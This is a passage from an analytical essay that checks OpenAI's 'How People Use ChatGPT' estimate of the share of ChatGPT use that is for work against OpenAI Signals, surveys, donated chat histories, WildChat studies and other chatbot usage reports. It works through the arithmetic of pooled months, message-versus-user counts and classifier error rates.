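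The intent labels describe the form of a request but not its stakes. OpenAI's prompt gives both a trivia question about American presidents and a question about choosing a health plan as examples of asking. This complicates the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT creates value mainly through decision support, because asking includes many messages in which nobody is deciding anything. "How People Use ChatGPT" also reports that asking messages score higher on quality. It measures quality by direct feedback from users and by the satisfaction classifier, but even the human labellers barely agreed on satisfaction.

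A label with four values, such as paid work, study, household tasks and leisure, would have addressed most of these objections with little extra effort. But labellers would also have disagreed more, since the line between household tasks and leisure is at least as blurred as the one around work.

### The work share since 2025

Ma and colleagues also benchmark their Australian data against a global work share of 37.3% from OpenAI Signals. The ten-point gap between this figure and the paper's 27% probably does not mean that work use rebounded.

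Ma and colleagues give no month for the figure, and it looks like an average over many months. In the Signals data they used, Technical Help makes up 13.8% of work messages. "How People Use ChatGPT" reports 18% for July 2024 and just over 10% for July 2025, so 13.8% falls between the two, as expected if the months were pooled. The Signals data start in July 2024, when nearly half of messages were still for work, so any average that includes the early months will be well above 27%.

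If the work share fell in a straight line from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025, it averaged about 36% from July 2024 to June 2025. If it then stayed at 27% until December 2025, the last month in version 1.0 of Signals, the average over all eighteen months was about 33%. Pooling the months could therefore explain roughly six points of the ten-point difference without any recovery in work use, or roughly nine if the average covered only the months to June 2025.

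Changes in method could account for the rest. Signals gives long conversations more weight than the paper does, which would raise the work share if work conversations tend to be longer. Signals also uses a smaller labelling model. Work use may really have increased too, but the 37.3% figure is not evidence that it did.

The paper and Signals both cover June 2025, and OpenAI publishes the Signals work share for each month. Any gap between the Signals figure for June and the paper's 27% must come from sampling or labelling, since both measure the same use. Changes in the work share after June 2025 within a single release of Signals are therefore a better guide to whether use has changed than a comparison with the paper.

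OpenAI's *From asking to doing*, published in August 2026, says that people are increasingly using ChatGPT for professional pursuits, but it gives no overall figure for the share of use that is for work. Its main statistic is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This compares two settings at one time, so it does not show a trend, and the ratio was already close to two in the 2025 paper. Outside work, "asking" is still the largest category.

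## Checking the results against surveys and outside data

OpenAI supplied the messages behind "How People Use ChatGPT", made the models that labelled them and employed most of the paper's authors. It also drew a policy message from the results, saying in its announcement that the spread of ChatGPT underscored its belief that "access to AI should be treated as a basic right". The paper's data on how many people use ChatGPT can't establish such a right.

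According to the Harvard Gazette, Deming, the outside author, was presenting his research at OpenAI's headquarters in spring 2025 when Chatterji, the company's chief economist, proposed a joint study using internal data. Deming's career does not depend on OpenAI, which is a safeguard. But he could not read the messages either, so he can vouch for the statistics more confidently than for the labels given to the messages.

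Researchers outside OpenAI can check only part of the work. Chatterji and colleagues offer their code on request, and it could reveal a mistake in the calculations, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun it on the original messages. The published prompts are more useful because anyone can apply them to other conversations. Outsiders can follow the trends in the Signals files, but OpenAI produced those with the same prompts, so agreement with the paper would show only that OpenAI can repeat its own result. According to the title page, at least one author also disclosed further relationships that may be relevant.

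OpenAI sells ChatGPT to employers, so it has little reason to invent the paper's headline finding of a 73% share for non-work use. The finding that only 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection is more convenient for the company, given public worry about people confiding in chatbots. This is one of the figures that the small WildChat test could barely check.

### Cunningham's departure

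In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The report, excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, relied on four anonymous sources, who said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham's. Cunningham, the ChatGPT paper's second author, left in September 2025, the month the paper came out. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

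Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to WIRED's sources as cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

This is a complaint about which findings OpenAI publishes, and it gives no particular reason to think that the 73% is wrong. METR, Cunningham's current employer, still mentions the research on ChatGPT use in his staff biography, *Tom Cunningham*. The allegation matters more for what may be missing, because readers of the published papers couldn't tell if OpenAI had shelved an unwelcome result from the same data.

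### Counting people and counting messages

Surveys of AI use don't depend on OpenAI, but their results can't be compared directly with the paper's figure for the share of messages related to work. The surveys count people, often in one country and across every AI tool, while the paper counts messages sent to ChatGPT worldwide.

Suppose 100 people send 20 messages each. Forty send half of their messages for work, and the other sixty send only personal messages.

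| | Users | Work messages | Personal messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some work use | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Personal use only | 60 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |

A survey would correctly show that 40% of users use the chatbot for work, while a message count would correctly show that 20% of messages are for work.

The gap also depends on who sends the most. Let *a* be the fraction of users with some work use, *w* the fraction of their messages that are for work, and *k* the number of messages they send for each one that a purely personal user sends. Then

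work share of messages = *akw* / (*ak* + 1 − *a*).

If the forty work users each sent three times as many messages as each of the other users, the work share would be 33% instead of 20%, and the survey result would not change.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Say that a year later, 50 of the 100 people use the chatbot for work. Each sends 10 work messages, as before, but now also 30 personal ones. The other 50 people send 40 personal messages each. The share of people using it for work has risen from 40% to 50%, while the work share of messages has fallen from 20% to 12.5%. So a survey showing more people using AI at work would not contradict the falling work share of messages in the ChatGPT paper.

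### What the surveys found

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. In late 2024, nearly 40% of them used generative AI, and 23% of those with jobs had used it for work in the previous week. That 23% is close to the 27% in *How People Use ChatGPT* only by coincidence, because it is a share of all employed people, including those who don't use generative AI. Among employed people who do, probably around half used it for work in a given week.

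Deming co-wrote both papers, so their research teams overlap. But the survey data did not come from OpenAI, and the Walmart Foundation paid for part of the survey.

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) surveyed American adults on 21–23 January 2025 and asked a question closer to the one in the ChatGPT paper. Among employed users of language models, 46% said their main purpose was personal and 32% said it was work.

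That result is best compared with the figures "How People Use ChatGPT" reports for users whose occupations were known, who sent between 40% and 57% of their messages for work, depending on occupation. If people in the Elon survey who use the tools mainly for work send 80% of their messages for work, those who use them mainly for personal purposes send 20%, and the remaining 22% of respondents send half, the overall work share would be 46%, which is within that range. The percentages assumed for each group are guesses, but the example shows that the survey and the logs can be consistent.

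The same survey found that about a quarter of users wrote computer code with a language model, whereas programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. If a quarter of ChatGPT users wrote code with it and sent as many messages on average as other users, only about one in six of their messages would have to be about programming to produce that 4.2%. The survey also covered coding with other products, which ChatGPT's logs don't include.

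### Do people report their use honestly?

Chatterji and colleagues said they preferred logs partly because self-reports can be biased, citing a 2025 draft by Ling and Imas. In the later version, *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas note that surveys in the same setting can produce estimates of AI use that differ by as much as 40 percentage points. To test whether embarrassment might be part of the reason, they asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers', since people may be franker about others than about themselves.

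Students' answers about their own use and other people's use differed by about 30 points. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, pointed out that students could be hiding their own use, overestimating other people's, or both. Kale suspects that students hide their use out of shame, because they don't want their peers to think they are dishonest or unable to do the work.

This is good evidence that students' answers about AI need checking, but weaker evidence that the answers of adults in general do. People have little reason to hide that they asked a chatbot for a recipe. At work the bias could go either way, because employees might conceal AI use from a suspicious manager or exaggerate it to an enthusiastic one. Embarrassment could therefore distort a survey's estimates of both total use and the balance between study, work and personal use.

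Logs avoid this problem but leave out much that surveys can cover, including people who don't use AI, users' reasons for using it, their use of rival products and how much time they save. Voncken (2025), a thesis from Delft, combined a survey with donated usage data, on the grounds that surveys and logs capture different parts of people's behaviour.

### Conversations that users donated

Data donation, in which people export their own chat histories and give them to researchers, lets researchers study conversations without depending on OpenAI for access. In the study of donated chats from September 2026, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use ranged from 55% of conversations in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil. Across the four countries, 20.8% of conversations were for work and 19.6% for coursework.

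The paper's 73% figure for non-work use includes coursework. In the donated chats, personal use alone is well below 73%, but personal use and coursework together make up 79%. That is six points above the ChatGPT figure, in a sample likely to contain less office work. The researchers recruited through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks, and many participants were students. Much of their work use involved CVs, job applications and client correspondence.

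The labels came from a prompt that Anthropic wrote to sort whole conversations into work, coursework and personal use. One of the two researchers labeled 194 conversations by hand without seeing the model's answers, and the researcher and the model agreed on 88%, a kappa of 0.82. The model's most common mistake was labeling a personal conversation as work, which it did 15 times. Its eight or nine other mistakes could have offset at most about half of these 15. If the same pattern held across the whole collection, the true work share would be between 13% and 18%.

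Unlike WildChat's users, the donors wrote most of their chats before anyone asked to see them. People with sensitive histories could still decline to take part.

The donated chats support the paper's finding that most use is personal, but not the steep fall in the work share. In India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the split between work and non-work hardly changed after mid-2024, while the work share in the paper's data fell by 20 points. Brazil did shift, from an almost even split in early 2023 to about 80% non-work.

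Most likely, these donors used ChatGPT so little for work in mid-2024 that the share had less room to fall. The global decline may also have been concentrated in richer countries with more office workers. A changing mix of countries could also have contributed, since OpenAI said adoption by May 2025 was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. But the paper's comparison of cohorts rules out new users in poorer countries as the main cause.

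#### Asking or expressing?

The donation study also seems to conflict with "How People Use ChatGPT," which described "asking" as a growing category. Among donors with long histories, asking fell by 10.6 points between their first three active months and their last three, while "expressing" rose by 13.7 points to roughly a fifth of conversations.

Much of that fifth is error. When the classifier labelled a conversation as expressing, the human reader agreed only 35% of the time, though it caught 78% of the conversations that the reader put in that category. Applied to a measured share of 20%, those rates give a true share of about 9%:

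0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 0.09.

That is close to the 11% in the ChatGPT paper, although the two studies define expressing slightly differently. At those rates, the classifier would also mislabel about 14% of all other conversations as expressing. Yet in the early months it gave only a few percent of all conversations that label, so its mistakes have probably become more common and probably account for some of the apparent growth.

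Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could investigate why because they could read the conversations. One of them read 100 "expressing" conversations from each country and found that nearly all also contained a request. A user might describe a long-distance relationship at length and then ask whether the age gap was acceptable in India. If people now give more background before asking a question, the classifier could record a fall in asking even though they ask as much as before.

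### OpenAI's prompt on Australian chats

Ma and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, applied OpenAI's published work prompt to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia. The prompt labelled 61.1% of them as work, compared with 37.3% from OpenAI Signals. They suggest that Australians may use ChatGPT for work more than people elsewhere do.

They also ran the same procedure on 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries, and the work share was 40.9% in the United Kingdom, 51.0% in the United States, 53.0% in Canada and 83.8% in China. Every country in the comparison was above the Signals figure, so a large part of the 24-point gap probably comes from WildChat or the labelling rather than from anything about Australia.

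The sample doesn't represent Australia well either. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the conversations and Yoruba, a West African language, for 3.1%, far more than the share of Australians who speak each language. A few heavy users could explain this, or people abroad whose internet connections appeared to be Australian. The public release of WildChat also leaves out conversations that its filters flagged as toxic, and few of those were probably for work.

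Another problem is that Ma and colleagues define work inconsistently. Their description of the method counts academic and "productivity-oriented" requests as work, but the prompt in their appendix is OpenAI's and refers only to "work/employment".

Their results suggest that the classifier labelled a good deal of study as work. Practical Guidance made up 14.7% of conversations, and the classifier labelled 79.6% of those as work, so only about 3% of all conversations were non-work Practical Guidance. Tutoring, which is part of Practical Guidance, made up 5.9% of all conversations. Even if all the non-work Practical Guidance conversations were tutoring, the classifier would still have labelled almost half of tutoring conversations as work.

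Relabelling all tutoring as non-work would lower the 61.1% by less than six percentage points. Relabelling coursework in other categories, such as essays under Writing, might lower it further, but the published totals don't show by how much.

The Washington Post's hand-sorted WildChat sample gives another reason for doubt, since work, homework and coding combined made up only 40% of its queries. The samples differ, but a gap that large is reason to have people check the labels. Ma and colleagues did not do this for the work label, because OpenAI had already validated the prompt. But OpenAI validated it with a particular model, and a different model given the same prompt can classify different messages as work.

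Their result is therefore weak evidence against the 27%. It does show that publishing a prompt is not enough to make a measurement repeatable.

### Other chatbots and other labels

Anthropic published its third Economic Index, a report on how people use Claude, on the same day as the ChatGPT paper. *What ChatGPT Users Want* compared the two. Anthropic found that people were increasingly handing whole tasks to Claude, while the ChatGPT paper found that "doing" was becoming less common relative to "asking". These findings can both be true, because programming is the most common use of Claude and Anthropic classified only conversations that matched a task in some occupation, whereas the ChatGPT paper classified everything, including small talk.

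*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026), a Microsoft study, shows how much the labels matter. It analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with the free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. It used five categories from research on how people spend their time (schooling, market work, household production, personal care and leisure) instead of a yes-or-no work label.

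Schooling was the leading use in two thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries, while leisure was more common in richer ones. Household production and personal care together were the main use for fewer than 10% of users. Study and leisure were far more prominent, which is evidence against treating most non-work use as home production, at least for this product in 2024.

Daepp and Slaughter included up to 250 users from each country, so a small country could count as much as India, and they kept only people with at least five conversations. Their figures are therefore not worldwide averages. Their market work category is also broader than OpenAI's work label because it includes job hunting and projects that might improve someone's career.

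Their classifier, unlike OpenAI's, read a model-written summary of each user's sampled conversations alongside the conversation it had to label. This improved the labels substantially. For example, a question about lifting a patient is more likely to be about work if the same person has also asked about shift rotas. Giving a classifier only one conversation, as OpenAI did, protects privacy but makes such cases harder to label.

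In Daepp and Slaughter's study, two researchers also read and labelled 1,346 real conversations from the product being studied, after software had removed personal details. The labels were for developing and testing the classifier. The two researchers gave the same label to only 69.8% of the test conversations.
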